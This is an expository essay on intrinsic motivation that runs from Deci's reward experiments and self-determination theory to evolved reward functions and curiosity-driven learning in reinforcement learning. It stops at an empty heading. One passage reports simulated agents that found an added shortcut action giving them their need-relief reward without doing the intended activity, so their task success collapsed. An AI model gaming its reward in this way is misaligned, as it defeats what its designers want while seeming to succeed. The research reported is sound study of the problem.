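In the 1960s behaviourists expected people to do more of an activity while they were paid for it, and to return to their old level once the payments stopped. Edward Deci suspected that they would drop below that level. He reported three experiments in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971). In the first, 24 students worked on the Soma puzzle, a set of blocks that fit together into many shapes, in three sessions on different days. Twelve were never paid. The other twelve earned a dollar for each shape they completed in the second session, and were told in the third that the money had run out.

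In the middle of each session the experimenter made an excuse and left the room for eight minutes. The students could do whatever they liked, such as read magazines or carry on with the puzzle, while an observer behind a one-way mirror timed how long they spent on it. Time spent on the task during this free-choice period became the standard measure of intrinsic motivation. Between the first and third sessions, the paid group's puzzle time fell by 77.6 seconds (about a sixth of the break) relative to the unpaid group's, according to Lavorata (2013) in *Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*.

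In *Beyond Reinforcement*, Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019) describe the result as only marginally significant and doubt that a leading journal would publish it today. Richard Ryan is a sympathetic critic, having spent decades developing Deci's ideas with him.

The second experiment was smaller still, with two teams of four headline writers at a student newspaper. One team earned 50 cents a headline for three weeks. After the payments stopped, the paid team barely got faster, while the unpaid team kept speeding up. Deci took speed as a sign of interest, though people may have other reasons for working quickly. In the third experiment, he returned to the Soma puzzle and used praise instead of money. The praised students stayed interested, while the control group's interest declined.

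Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett reported a similar effect in 1973. They studied nursery-school children aged three to five who already liked drawing. One group agreed to draw in order to win a certificate, a second drew and then got the same certificate as a surprise, and a third drew without expecting or getting anything. Days later the researchers watched what the children did when they were free to choose. Those who had drawn for the certificate spent 8.59 per cent of their time drawing, against 16.73 per cent for those who had got nothing. (Lavorata, who gives these figures, describes them as percentages of children, but Lepper and his colleagues were measuring time.) The children who got a surprise certificate did not lose interest, so the harm came from drawing in order to get the certificate rather than from receiving it.

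The effect also appears in children too young to have thought much about their own motives. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found in 2008 that toddlers of about 20 months nearly always tried to help when an adult dropped something. Each time they helped after that, some toddlers got a cube that worked a jingling toy, some got thanks, and some got no response. Later, those who had earned cubes helped less often than the other two groups.

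### Which rewards reduce interest

By the 1990s psychologists had run over a hundred such experiments and disagreed about what they showed. Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled the results in 1994 and concluded that the undermining effect was minimal and mattered little for schools. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) answered with *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards*, which covered 128 studies and separated rewards by what a person had to do to get them. They measured each effect as *d*, the difference between the rewarded and unrewarded groups divided by the typical spread within a group.

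| Reward | Free-choice behaviour | Self-reported interest |
|---|---|---|
| For working on the task | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| For completing the task | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| For doing the task well | −0.28 | No significant effect |
| Positive feedback | +0.33 | +0.31 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.40 means the average rewarded person would score higher than about 34 out of 100 unrewarded people. The effect is moderate, and it was larger for children than for college students.

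Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) argue in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* that Cameron and Pierce's analysis was seriously flawed. Lavorata reports one complaint, that it left out about a fifth of the effects. Ryan and colleagues add that a related 1996 analysis, which called the undermining effect a "myth", contained wrong numbers and misclassified studies. These charges all come from one side of the dispute, but the table suggests why an overall average could mislead even if every number in it were right. Praise raises interest and expected payments lower it, so the average for "reward" depends largely on how many studies of each kind it includes.

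Deci argued that a reward's effect depends on how people interpret it. He drew on Richard de Charms, who distinguished between feeling like the "origin" of one's actions and feeling like a "pawn". Deci thought a reward can reduce people's interest by making them feel that someone else is controlling what they do, or increase it by informing them that they are good at the task. Payment for doing well may reduce interest less than payment for taking part because only the former gives people information about their skill. In a follow-up experiment in 1972, Deci paid people just for turning up, and their interest did not fall.

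The third column of the table does not fit well with the claim that people stop enjoying the task, because payment changed their behavior considerably more than their reported interest. People may report their feelings inaccurately, or they may still like the puzzle but feel that, without pay, it is no longer their job to do it.

Less interest does not always mean worse performance. A 2014 meta-analysis by Christopher Cerasoli and colleagues, covering schools and workplaces, found that incentives better predict how much people do, while intrinsic motivation better predicts how well they do it. Payment can also make people slightly worse at a delicate task while it lasts. *Motivated for near impossibility* describes an experiment in which people tried to stop a stopwatch at exactly five seconds. Those playing for money stopped it at 4.919 seconds on average, and those playing for nothing at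 4.945.

### Programmers who work for pay or for fun

Most of these experiments were brief, and the participants were students or children. Researchers can study adults over longer periods in open-source software, where some programmers earn a salary for work that others do in their spare time. In *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software*, Omidmand and Nosratabadi (2026) pooled 41 studies of contributors to open-source and similar projects, such as citizen science.

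Contributors who were paid or who cared about money enjoyed the work slightly more, with a correlation of 0.21 across 11 samples. If money drove out enjoyment, they should have enjoyed it less. One comparison did support that idea, because enjoyment was much more weakly linked to effort where money was on offer (0.10) than where it was not (0.51). However, three of the four samples without money came from a single article, so Omidmand and Nosratabadi do not treat this as a valid test.

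These findings don't refute Deci, because companies may hire the volunteers who most enjoy programming, and a programmer whose enjoyment fell after being hired could still enjoy the work more than most. Omidmand and Nosratabadi accept that correlations can't rule this out and recommend following the same people before and after pay begins. A salary also differs from a dollar per puzzle because it frees up working hours. Actual payment was more closely related to effort (0.34) than expecting or wanting money was (0.17).

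They also found that people's intrinsic motives, including enjoyment and a sense of belonging, predicted their plans to keep contributing (0.49) much better than they predicted the work people actually did (0.21). For extrinsic motives, the figures were close (0.32 and 0.28). This is a reason to trust Deci's method of timing people from behind a mirror more than a questionnaire.

### Growth and the needs behind it

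Deci and Ryan developed these ideas into self-determination theory, which holds that people have three basic psychological needs. Autonomy is the sense of acting by one's own choice, competence is the sense of being effective and getting better at things, and relatedness is the sense of caring for other people and being cared for by them. The theory treats these needs as something like nutrients that people do badly without, whatever their culture or aims.

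Di Domenico and Ryan (2017), in *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation*, call intrinsic motivation "an organismic growth process". They use "growth" mainly to mean an increase in what a person knows and can do. They hold that people and other animals are born with a tendency to explore, take on challenges and extend their abilities. Other people can support this tendency or get in its way, but they don't have to create it with rewards. Autonomy and competence are the needs that matter most for this tendency.

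This makes growth the function of intrinsic motivation, but not necessarily anyone's goal, as with the kitten and its ball of wool. Di Domenico and Ryan accept this, and cite evidence that feelings of competence and autonomy keep people at activities even when they aren't aiming at the survival benefits. They also connect the theory with the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp's SEEKING system, a set of dopamine circuits that keeps mammals exploring. They describe the system as a "goad without a goal" because it has no particular object until the animal discovers something useful.

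The need for competence comes closer to making growth a goal, because Di Domenico and Ryan define it partly as a "sense of growing mastery". Someone who wanted this feeling would have a reason to leave a puzzle they had mastered for a harder one. But people can feel this without improving. In Deci's experiment with praise, the experimenter told students who failed to complete a puzzle that it was very difficult and that they had been progressing well. If this kept them interested, they were responding to a belief about their progress that an experimenter could give them.

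### Success in the scanner

Murayama, Matsumoto and colleagues (2010) looked for the undermining effect in the brain in *Neural basis of the undermining effect of monetary reward on intrinsic motivation*. Their participants played the stopwatch game in a scanner. Half knew in advance that they would earn money for each success. The other half expected no money but got a comparable sum afterwards. In a second session, both groups knew they would earn nothing for success. After each session, participants had free time outside the scanner, when they could play again if they wanted.

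In the first session, success produced more activity than failure in the striatum and midbrain, even in the group playing for nothing. These regions were more active in the group playing for money. In the second session, they were less active in the group that had earned money than in the other group. People with less activity there also tended to play less in their free time.

Murayama and colleagues conclude that a single valuation system in the brain combines the value of the money with the value of the task, which would mean that the brain values extrinsic and intrinsic rewards on a common scale. The scans are consistent with this, but they track blood flow through regions containing a vast number of neurons, so they can't show whether the same cells respond to both rewards. They also can't show that the paid group enjoyed the game less, because activity in these regions may reflect what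 Berridge and Robinson call "wanting" rather than pleasure.

Marsden, Ma and colleagues (2014) found the reverse relationship in another scanning experiment, published as *Diminished neural responses predict enhanced intrinsic motivation and sensitivity to external incentive*. Participants with weaker responses spent more time on the task in the free-choice period, so a weak response is not a reliable sign of lost interest.

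### Whether "intrinsic motivation" explains anything

In his 1971 paper, Deci called people intrinsically motivated when they get "no apparent rewards except the activity itself", and he measured this by watching whether they carried on without pay. If the only evidence that a student is intrinsically motivated is that the student is still playing with the blocks, then explaining the playing by intrinsic motivation just repeats the observation.

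Kou Murayama, who led the stopwatch study, has since developed this objection with Hayley Jach in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. They argue that psychologists treat concepts such as a need for competence as causes of behaviour, when each is a black box, a label for a cluster of related outcomes. They would rather work out the computations inside the box. For example, someone notices a gap in what they know, finds it rewarding to close the gap, and so learns to look for more gaps. "Intrinsic motivation" would then be a name for the resulting pattern of behaviour.

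A behaviourist can accept this explanation and still find it incomplete. If closing a gap in one's knowledge is rewarding, then like other rewards it should lose its appeal when it comes too easily and regain it as appetite builds. A person playing solitaire could declare victory at any moment, but knows from experience that cheating makes the win worthless. An explanation based on information would have to account for why the player waits to win by the rules.

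Defenders of self-determination theory can reply that, unlike a mere label, it makes predictions. It predicts that payment for completing a puzzle will reduce interest and that praise and surprise gifts will not, which is roughly what the experiments show. This answers the charge of circularity as long as researchers can tell whether a reward feels controlling before they see its effect. They have not always been able to. In one of Deci's 1972 experiments, praise increased men's interest but not women's, and he had to find an explanation afterwards. Even when the predictions are right, they don't explain how the brain turns a feeling of being controlled into less time with the puzzle. Murayama and Jach want to explain that process.

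### Why the rewards do not simply add up

Reinforcement learning offers a precise version of the view that Deci was arguing against. When a designer gives a program both kinds of reward signal, the usual method is to add them:

$$r = r^{\text{ext}} + \beta\, r^{\text{int}}$$

Here β is a fixed weight on the intrinsic signal. Suppose that working on the puzzle produces an intrinsic signal of 2, the payment adds 3, and β is 1. After enough paid sessions, the program will value the puzzle at 5. If the payment then stops and the program corrects its estimate by half of the error each time, the estimate will fall to 3.5, then 2.75, then 2.375, approaching 2. The estimate will be too high for a while, but it will never drop below 2. A program told that the payment had stopped could go straight back to 2. Neither program would reproduce what happened to Deci's students, who became less interested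 than their unpaid peers. MindBlog (2011) quotes Murayama's team calling the undermining effect a challenge for economic and reinforcement learning theories, because these tend to assume that more money always means more motivation.

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Neurocognitive effects of interest on reward valuation and effort investment*, compare two explanations. The older one, overjustification, is close to Deci's. People come to see the payment as their reason for doing the task, so when it stops they no longer have a reason. The rival explanation, contrast, is that people compare the unpaid puzzle with the paid one they have got used to, and it seems worse. Animals, which presumably don't reflect on their reasons, also respond badly when an experimenter cuts their usual reward.

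Shin and colleagues connect contrast with a negative reward prediction error, since the puzzle is now less rewarding than expected. But the calculation above already includes that error, and it only returns the estimate to its starting value. For interest to fall below that, the disappointment itself would have to make the puzzle less appealing. Contrast does explain why a surprise payment is harmless, because nobody expected it. Praise is harder for it to explain, since people can also get used to praise and miss it when it stops.

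If contrast were a general rule, it should also work in reverse, and losing an interesting task should make people less willing to work for the pay that remained. Shin and colleagues tested this with 42 students who typed strings of meaningless letters for money. Between two rounds of this task, half of the students typed real words in a game-like format and the other half typed them as plain text. Afterwards, the game group found the meaningless typing slightly more interesting and were more willing to do it again (5.02 out of 7, against 3.68). The two groups did not differ reliably in how much they typed once the pay had stopped. A second experiment, with 43 students in a scanner, found no clear difference in willingness, though the group that had seen funny pictures responded more strongly to success in the boring round that followed.

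So losing an interesting task did not reduce the appeal of pay in the way that losing pay reduces interest in a task. The experiments were small and used different tasks from Deci's, but they are evidence against treating the two rewards as interchangeable. The brain may well combine them when a person decides what to do next, but the undermining effect shows that their values are not fixed, because an expected payment can change how much the person values the activity later. A designer could imitate this by lowering β whenever a program predicts an extrinsic reward, but would seldom have a reason to.

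## Simulated agents whose rewards were chosen by evolution

In a reinforcement learning program, the designer decides which events produce a reward signal, but nobody did this for animals. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, yet animals want many things besides offspring. Barto quotes the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who asked in 2006 why people should want anything else. They answered that someone who fully understood how the world works would do best by caring only about descendants. Because real people understand it less well, they leave more descendants if they also want food and sex.

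*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) tested this idea by having a computer search for the rewards that would best serve a simulated animal. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) extended the work.

Each simulated agent starts life knowing nothing about its surroundings. It has one reward function, fixed for life, and learns to collect as much reward as it can. When its life is over, a separate fitness function scores the whole of it, for instance by counting meals. The agent never receives this score. The computer repeats the process in many environments, averages the scores, and moves on to the next reward function. The winner is the function whose learners have the highest average fitness:

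$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in R}\; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, e\rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

Here *R* is the set of reward functions to try, *e* is an environment drawn from the range *P*, *A(r)* is an agent that learns from the reward function *r*, *h* is that agent's whole life in *e*, and *F(h)* is its fitness. The set *R* always includes functions that reward fitness itself, so by definition the best function in *R* can't do worse than those. The experiments were meant to find out whether the best function does better, and what it rewards.

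The team tried thousands of reward functions and kept the best. This search stands in for natural selection, but nothing in it reproduces or mutates.

### Why opening a box became rewarding

In the main experiment, each agent lives on a 6-by-6 grid. Walls with gaps divide the grid into four rooms, and two of the four corners each hold a box. The boxes stay in the same corners for an agent's whole life, but their locations vary from agent to agent.

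A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent can eat only during that step. Then the box is fully open and the food has escaped. An open box has a one-in-ten chance of closing at each step, and when it closes, it contains food again. Each meal makes the agent full for one step and adds 1 to its fitness.

In one version of the experiment there was food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the more revealing version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half, so nothing it did in that time could raise its fitness. The team tested 54,000 reward functions. Each one gave a number to every combination of hunger and the state of the boxes, and ignored where the agent was. These were the best in the version with the late food:

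| Situation | Best reward function | Best function that rewards only eating |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, a box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Adding the same amount to every number in a column doesn't change which behaviour is best. With 0.05 added, the best function pays 0 for ordinary hunger, 0.04 for a half-open box, and 0.35 or 0.55 for a meal. Opening a box therefore earns a small reward even when the box is empty. The other function pays nothing for it. (The negative numbers do have a use. An agent begins with estimates near zero, so whatever it has tried looks slightly worse than what it hasn't, and this makes it explore.)

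During the first half of their lives, when there was no food, agents with the best reward function ran back and forth opening empty boxes. By the time food appeared, after step 10,000, they knew the way to both boxes, and their fitness then rose at an almost steady rate. Agents rewarded only for eating started slowly because they still had to learn that opening a box leads to food. They also settled for waiting by one box until it closed, which takes longer on average than walking to the other box. Some reward functions made agents keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents ate less.

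Opening boxes came to be rewarding because agents in every environment had to open one to eat. The search could build the value of opening boxes into the reward function, but each agent had to learn the route to the boxes for itself, because their locations varied between environments. Singh and colleagues note that a suitable learner with unlimited time in an unchanging world could do equally well if it were rewarded only for eating.

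The researchers helped the search by letting rewards depend on the state of the boxes and by setting the rate at which boxes close so that visiting both would be advantageous. The experiment shows that selection can make an apparently useless activity rewarding in itself, but it isn't evidence that this is how Harlow's monkeys came to like puzzles.

The agents also grew, in that they became better at reaching and opening boxes long before this brought them any food. But the reward function has no term for improvement, and it gives the same reward for the thousandth opening as for the first. The agents acquired their skill while pursuing half-open boxes.

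### The critic inside the organism

Barto redraws the usual diagram of the reinforcement learning loop to fit animals. He divides the environment in two so that the critic, the part that issues reward signals, is inside the organism.

| Part of the diagram | What it does | Inside the organism? | Inside the learning component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| External environment | Produces sensations and responds to actions | No | No |
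| Internal environment | Holds hunger, memories and expectations, and turns decisions into actions | Yes | No |
| Critic, within the internal environment | Issues reward signals | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning agent | Learns from the signals and makes decisions | Yes | Yes |

The critic is outside the learning component because the learner must not have complete control over its own reward. All reward signals are internal to the organism, and, as Barto points out, the learning process works the same way wherever they come from. Any difference between intrinsic and extrinsic reward must therefore lie in what the critic responds to.

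The critic can respond to anything in the internal environment, including what the organism remembers and expects. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis give the example of Jürgen Schmidhuber's artificial curiosity, which rewards a program for improving its predictions.

In a second experiment from 2010, the search favored a reward function that used memory. The agent, drawn as a bird, lived on a 3 by 3 grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and the bird could see it only from the same square. Once eaten, the worm reappeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The reward function could give weight to eating and to doing things the bird had not done recently. The term for the latter was 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same square. This term is 0 if the bird repeats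 an action after one step, 0.5 after two steps, and 0.9 after ten.

The best function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to the neglected actions. Over 10,000 steps, birds that learned from it ate about 409 worms. Birds that moved at random ate about 61. Birds whose only reward was eating ate about one, because they wrongly planned as if worms stay where the bird last found them, and they got stuck.

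The successful bird explores all its life but doesn't keep growing. Once it has learned the layout, it can discover only where the worm is now, and that knowledge is out of date after the next meal. An animal can therefore keep seeking novelty without coming to know more.

### A continuum from food to play

From these experiments Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic reward differ only in degree. Some rewarding behaviour, such as eating, contributes directly to evolutionary success, while play contributes through a longer and less certain chain of events. They call a reward extrinsic when the behaviour contributes more directly and intrinsic when it contributes less directly. They add that even sex only predicts reproductive success, so strictly speaking every reward that evolution has built in is intrinsic to some extent.

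Barto compares this with how a program learns backgammon. The program comes to value an early move because such moves tend to lead to a win much later. Evolution similarly makes an activity rewarding because the activity has tended to lead to descendants, but this learning takes place over generations. He also compares intrinsic motivation to basic research, which scientists do without a practical aim but often turns out to be useful. An observer looking at a single experiment might be unable to tell whether it was basic or applied research.

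The continuum also helps explain why typical intrinsic rewards, such as those for novelty and surprise, depend on what the animal already knows. Places and foods change between generations, but each animal inherits much the same kind of memory and expectations, so selection can favor rewards that depend on them.

This is a convincing account of where intrinsic rewards come from. An animal can enjoy something useless because the activity was useful to its ancestors. The account is less convincing about what makes a reward intrinsic, as one of the team's own experiments shows. In the 2009 paper, some agents lived in a world with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating added to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Every reward function that beat the best one that rewarded only eating also penalised thirst, and the ideal penalty was 0.04. With a much larger penalty, agents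 spent so much time avoiding thirst that they didn't eat enough.

Singh and colleagues call the reward for water extrinsic and the reward for opening boxes intrinsic. But drinking adds nothing to fitness by itself, while opening a full box puts food one step away. If the labels depended on how directly an act contributes to fitness, opening a full box would be at least as extrinsic as drinking. The labels seem to follow the ordinary idea that drinking meets a bodily need and playing with boxes doesn't.

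The classification changes again if the test is whether anyone could give the reward without the activity. The reward function in the boxes experiment rewards a half-open box no matter who opened it. If an experimenter opened the boxes by remote control, a hungry agent could collect its 0.04 without lifting a lid, so this reward is extrinsic. The bird's reward for neglected actions is intrinsic, since no one can give it to a bird that hasn't acted. The two rewards are close together on Barto's continuum, because both lead to food indirectly.

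*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses another definition, under which a reward is intrinsic if it is computed only from what the agent observes during its life. The agents in these experiments can observe their own hunger, so even the reward for eating is intrinsic by this definition.

Barto's continuum therefore explains where intrinsic rewards come from, but it replaces the psychologists' distinction, which depends on how a reward relates to the activity, with one that depends on how the activity helped the animal's ancestors. Knowing how an activity helped their ancestors would not help to predict that paying Deci's students would reduce their interest. Barto still considers the psychologists' definition good enough for most purposes.

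### Agents that need a different reward

An engineer can use the same method, replacing fitness with their own goal. Engineers usually reward a program directly for what they want it to do, such as giving it a point for each worm eaten. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) asked when a different reward would serve the engineer's goal better.

They returned to the bird and the worm, but now the bird could see the worm from anywhere and could plan only a fixed number of moves ahead. In the worst position, it had to look eight moves ahead to foresee a meal. With no planning, the bird moved at random whatever its reward. With eight moves or more, a reward for eating alone worked as well as any other. Between these limits, adding the reward for neglected actions helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two extra moves of planning. A bird rewarded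 only for eating has no reason to prefer any direction if it looks three moves ahead and finds no worm. The added reward sends it into corridors it hasn't visited lately, until a worm comes within range.

The researchers conjecture that the same holds generally. An agent that could always find the behaviour that best served its designer's goal would gain nothing by pursuing something else. It might still explore, but only when it expected to learn something useful for that goal. On this view, an agent benefits from liking exploration for its own sake only if it is bad at working out when exploration will help.

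The best extra reward also depends on the agent's weakness. In another experiment, an agent's sensors couldn't distinguish the two squares of a dark room. When its only reward was eating, it kept going in and out on the same side, predicting that it would come out on the other, and ate 0.014 worms per step. The best reward function penalised the agent for visiting places where its predictions had often been wrong. The agent then took the longer route around the room and ate 0.090 worms per step, almost as many as the best route outside the room would allow. This penalty is nearly the reverse of curiosity, although the function also included a small reward for actions the agent had seldom tried.

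The early searches tested every candidate reward function on complete lifetimes, which takes a lot of computation. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, instead adjusted the reward function during the agent's lifetime. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) returned to whole lifetimes but made the search more efficient. Its method calculates how a small change in the reward would have affected what the agent learned, and therefore how well it performed over its lifetime, then adjusts the reward accordingly.

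Researchers have since let computers write reward functions as programs. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes a system in which a language model drafts reward functions from a description of the task, then improves the ones that worked best. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) describes a search for a program that scores how interesting a new mathematical idea is. A system that builds theories receives this score as its intrinsic reward, and the search favours programs that lead to the most extrinsic reward in the long run.

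Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested an evolved reward on a task it had not been tuned for. The agents had to fetch objects and unlock doors in small grid worlds. Besides a reward for finishing the task, they had four simulated needs, which they could relieve by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, or opening or closing things. An evolutionary search tuned the needs on two tasks. On a third, agents with these needs did better than agents with only the task reward, but only 4 of 20 learned to solve it reliably. All 20 did so with a reward that Metoyer designed by hand, using events specific to that task.

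Metoyer then returned the agents to one of the original tasks and added an action that set every need to zero. The action immediately gave an agent the full reward for relieving its needs, without it having to touch anything. The average success rate during training fell from 83 per cent to 14 per cent, which was worse than with the task reward alone. No such shortcut had been available during the search, just as Olds's electrodes had played no part in natural selection. Even when evolution has tuned a reward to encourage useful activity, an agent can sometimes get the reward without the activity, and it may discover this before its designer does.

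### Whether every goal can be a reward

All this work assumes that a reward function can express an agent's goals. Richard Sutton makes this assumption explicit in his reward hypothesis, which is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. If the hypothesis is true, the goal of growth must correspond to some reward.

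The hypothesis depends heavily on what "goal" means. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) notes that reinforcement learning researchers use the word both for maximising reward and for concrete accomplishments such as grasping a spoon. If a goal is just a particular way of behaving, the hypothesis is trivially true because, as *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows, a designer can give the agent +1 whenever it behaves that way and −1 whenever it doesn't.

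In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, or sequences of observations and actions. They prove that a reward function that depends only on the agent's latest experience can express these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. An agent must be able to compare any two prospects, and its preferences must not form a cycle. Mixing each of two prospects with the same third prospect must not reverse the preference between them. If the agent prefers one prospect to a second, and the second to a third, it must consider some gamble between the first and third exactly as good as the second.

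Reasonable goals can violate these axioms. Suppose a taxi company wants the fastest service that keeps average energy use to 10 units a trip. It prefers slow trips that use 8 units to fast trips that use 12, because the fast trips break the limit. Now suppose that half of the taxi's trips are very slow and use only 4 units. If the other half are fast, the average is 8 units, which is within the limit, so the company now prefers fast trips to slow ones for that half. No sum of rewards can express this reversal. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with limits of this kind can also violate the axiom about gambles.

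The fifth axiom is new, and it concerns time. If *u* measures how good a history is, then putting the same experience *t* in front of two histories must shrink the difference between them by a factor γ(*t*) between 0 and 1, or leave it unchanged:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

A wish to keep learning can violate this axiom. A reader might value any book at 1 the first time and at 0 after that. Books A and B are equally good at first, so the difference between them is 0. After the reader has read A, reading it again leaves the total at 1, while reading B raises it to 2. The difference is now −1, and no γ multiplied by 0 gives −1.

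The problem disappears if the reward can depend on memory, because a signal of 1 for an unread book and 0 for a read one matches the reader's wish exactly. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by letting a designer's signal use more than the agent observes. Whether an experience adds to someone's knowledge always depends on what they knew before, so a reward for growth in knowledge needs some record of that earlier knowledge. In Barto's diagram, such a record is available to the critic in the organism's internal environment.

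In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) think the axioms exclude too much. The first axiom requires an agent to rank happiness against justice, or a walk on the beach against breakfast, and some philosophers think such things can't be compared on a single scale. The three researchers accept that the hypothesis has been useful but want others to consider different ways of describing goals. They also criticise the habit of treating learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop. They would rather study agents that keep improving, though an agent can keep improving without having improvement as its goal.

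A reward function may express a goal perfectly and still be a poor one to learn from. Giving a point for each worm eaten exactly expresses the goal of eating worms, but the birds that learned from this reward in the corridors, where they couldn't see the worm from a distance, ate about one worm in a lifetime.

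## An agent rewarded for its own learning

A designer who wants a program to keep learning can reward it for learning. The program predicts what will happen next, and its reward depends on how much its predictions have improved. This literally rewards growth in knowledge. The first, cruder version of this idea rewarded a program when its predictions were wrong.

### Why error is the wrong reward

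A wrong prediction is a sign that there may be something to learn. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, describes an earlier program of his that relied on this. It had a world model, which predicted what the program would observe after each action, and its reward rose with the model's error. He expected the program to seek out whatever its model predicted poorly, then move on to something else as the model improved and the errors shrank.

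But some errors never shrink. Suppose a program can watch either of two screens, one showing a pattern it can learn and the other showing random dots.

| Visit | Error, pattern | Error, dots | Decrease, pattern | Decrease, dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | – |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

If the reward is the error, the two screens give equal rewards on the first visit, but the dots give more from the second visit onwards. The program will learn to watch the dots, and it will have no reason to stop because its error there stays at 0.5. If the reward is the decrease in error, the pattern gives rewards of 0.2 and then 0.1, while the dots give none. Once the program has learned all it can about the pattern, neither screen gives any reward, and the program does best to look for a third.

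Schmidhuber made this change in 1991. Later researchers call the decrease in error "learning progress". It must be allowed to go negative, because errors on a random screen fluctuate in practice. An error of 0.6 on one visit and 0.4 on the next looks like progress of 0.2. If the program also loses 0.2 when the error goes back up, the fluctuations cancel out. If it counted only the decreases, it would keep getting rewards from the random dots forever.

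Gains and losses on a single screen add up to the first error minus the latest one. The pattern has yielded 0.3 so far and can yield at most 0.5 in total. Such a program can therefore keep earning reward only if it keeps finding new things to learn.

Schmidhuber tested the idea in a simulated world with 100 states. The world reacted to the program's actions partly at random and partly by fixed rules, and the program had to learn to predict the reactions. Its error on the predictable ones fell up to ten times faster than a randomly acting program's, because it soon concentrated on the states where its predictions could improve.

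Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, extends the idea from prediction to data compression. A program that finds a regularity in its past observations can store them in fewer bits, and its reward is the number of bits saved. If a discovery shrinks its history from 1,000 bits to 900, the reward is 100. The program soon stops getting reward from a dark room because there is nothing left to compress, and it gets none from white noise, which can't be compressed.

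What counts as noise depends on the learner. A program that only counts how often each digit follows another can't detect a pattern in the digits of π, though a short program can calculate them all. A source that gives the learner no reward now may become rewarding once the learner has better methods.

### Robots that look for progress

A physical robot faces the same problem. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) points out that a robot rewarded for prediction error might run into a wall at full speed repeatedly. The bounce obeys the laws of physics, but the robot would have to know every detail of its own body and the wall to predict it.

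Rewarding progress is also harder than in the example of the two screens, because nobody tells a robot where one activity stops and another begins. Kaplan and Oudeyer's *In search of the neural circuits of intrinsic motivation* (2007) explains that a robot that simply compares its present error with its error a moment ago would alternate between jumping against walls and standing still. When it stops hitting the wall, its error falls sharply, and it gets a large reward although it has learned nothing.

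The solution is to measure progress only among similar experiences. The robot stores its experiences and, when it has enough, splits them into two groups so that outcomes within each group are as uniform as possible. It later splits these groups the same way. Each group has its own predictor and error record. The robot measures progress within a group by comparing the average of the group's recent errors with the average from about 15 predictions earlier. It usually chooses the action whose group has recently shown the most progress, but sometimes acts at random.

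Oudeyer and his colleagues first tried this on a simulated robot that could drive around and make sounds near a toy. Sounds in one range of pitch made the toy move at random. Sounds in a second range made the toy jump to the robot, keeping the distance between them close to zero. Sounds in a third range made the toy stand still, and the robot had to learn how its own wheel speeds changed the distance.

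After about 250 random actions, the robot concentrated on making the toy jump to it, a result that was easy to predict. When it could learn no more from that, it switched to the harder task with the stationary toy. It largely ignored the sounds that made the toy move at random. Across 100 repetitions of the experiment, it learned the harder task about 2.6 times faster on average than a robot that acted at random. A robot that sought out prediction errors wasted its time on the random movements.

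The best-known experiment used a Sony AIBO, a four-legged robot, on a baby's play mat. It could turn its head, bite, bash with a leg and make sounds. The researchers placed toys around it, including one it could bite and a hanging one it could bash, along with a second robot programmed to answer its sounds. Each run took about half a day.

In a typical run that Kaplan and Oudeyer describe, the robot at first moved at random and mostly didn't look at the objects. Then it worked on one kind of action at a time, biting in all directions, looking around, barking, and bashing. Later it began to bite the toy it could bite and bash the one it could bash. Finally it turned to the other robot, making sounds and listening to the imitations. Nobody had programmed this order or told the robot that the other robot was interesting.

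But the researchers had given the robot the movements for biting and bashing, and put something on the mat to suit each. The experiment shows that a reward for progress can arrange a set of activities roughly from easy to hard. It couldn't show whether the robot would have continued to develop, because the mat offered a limited amount to learn.

People also seem to prefer tasks at which they are improving. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) cites experiments in which adults, and in one case four-year-olds, tended to choose such tasks.

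### The noisy television

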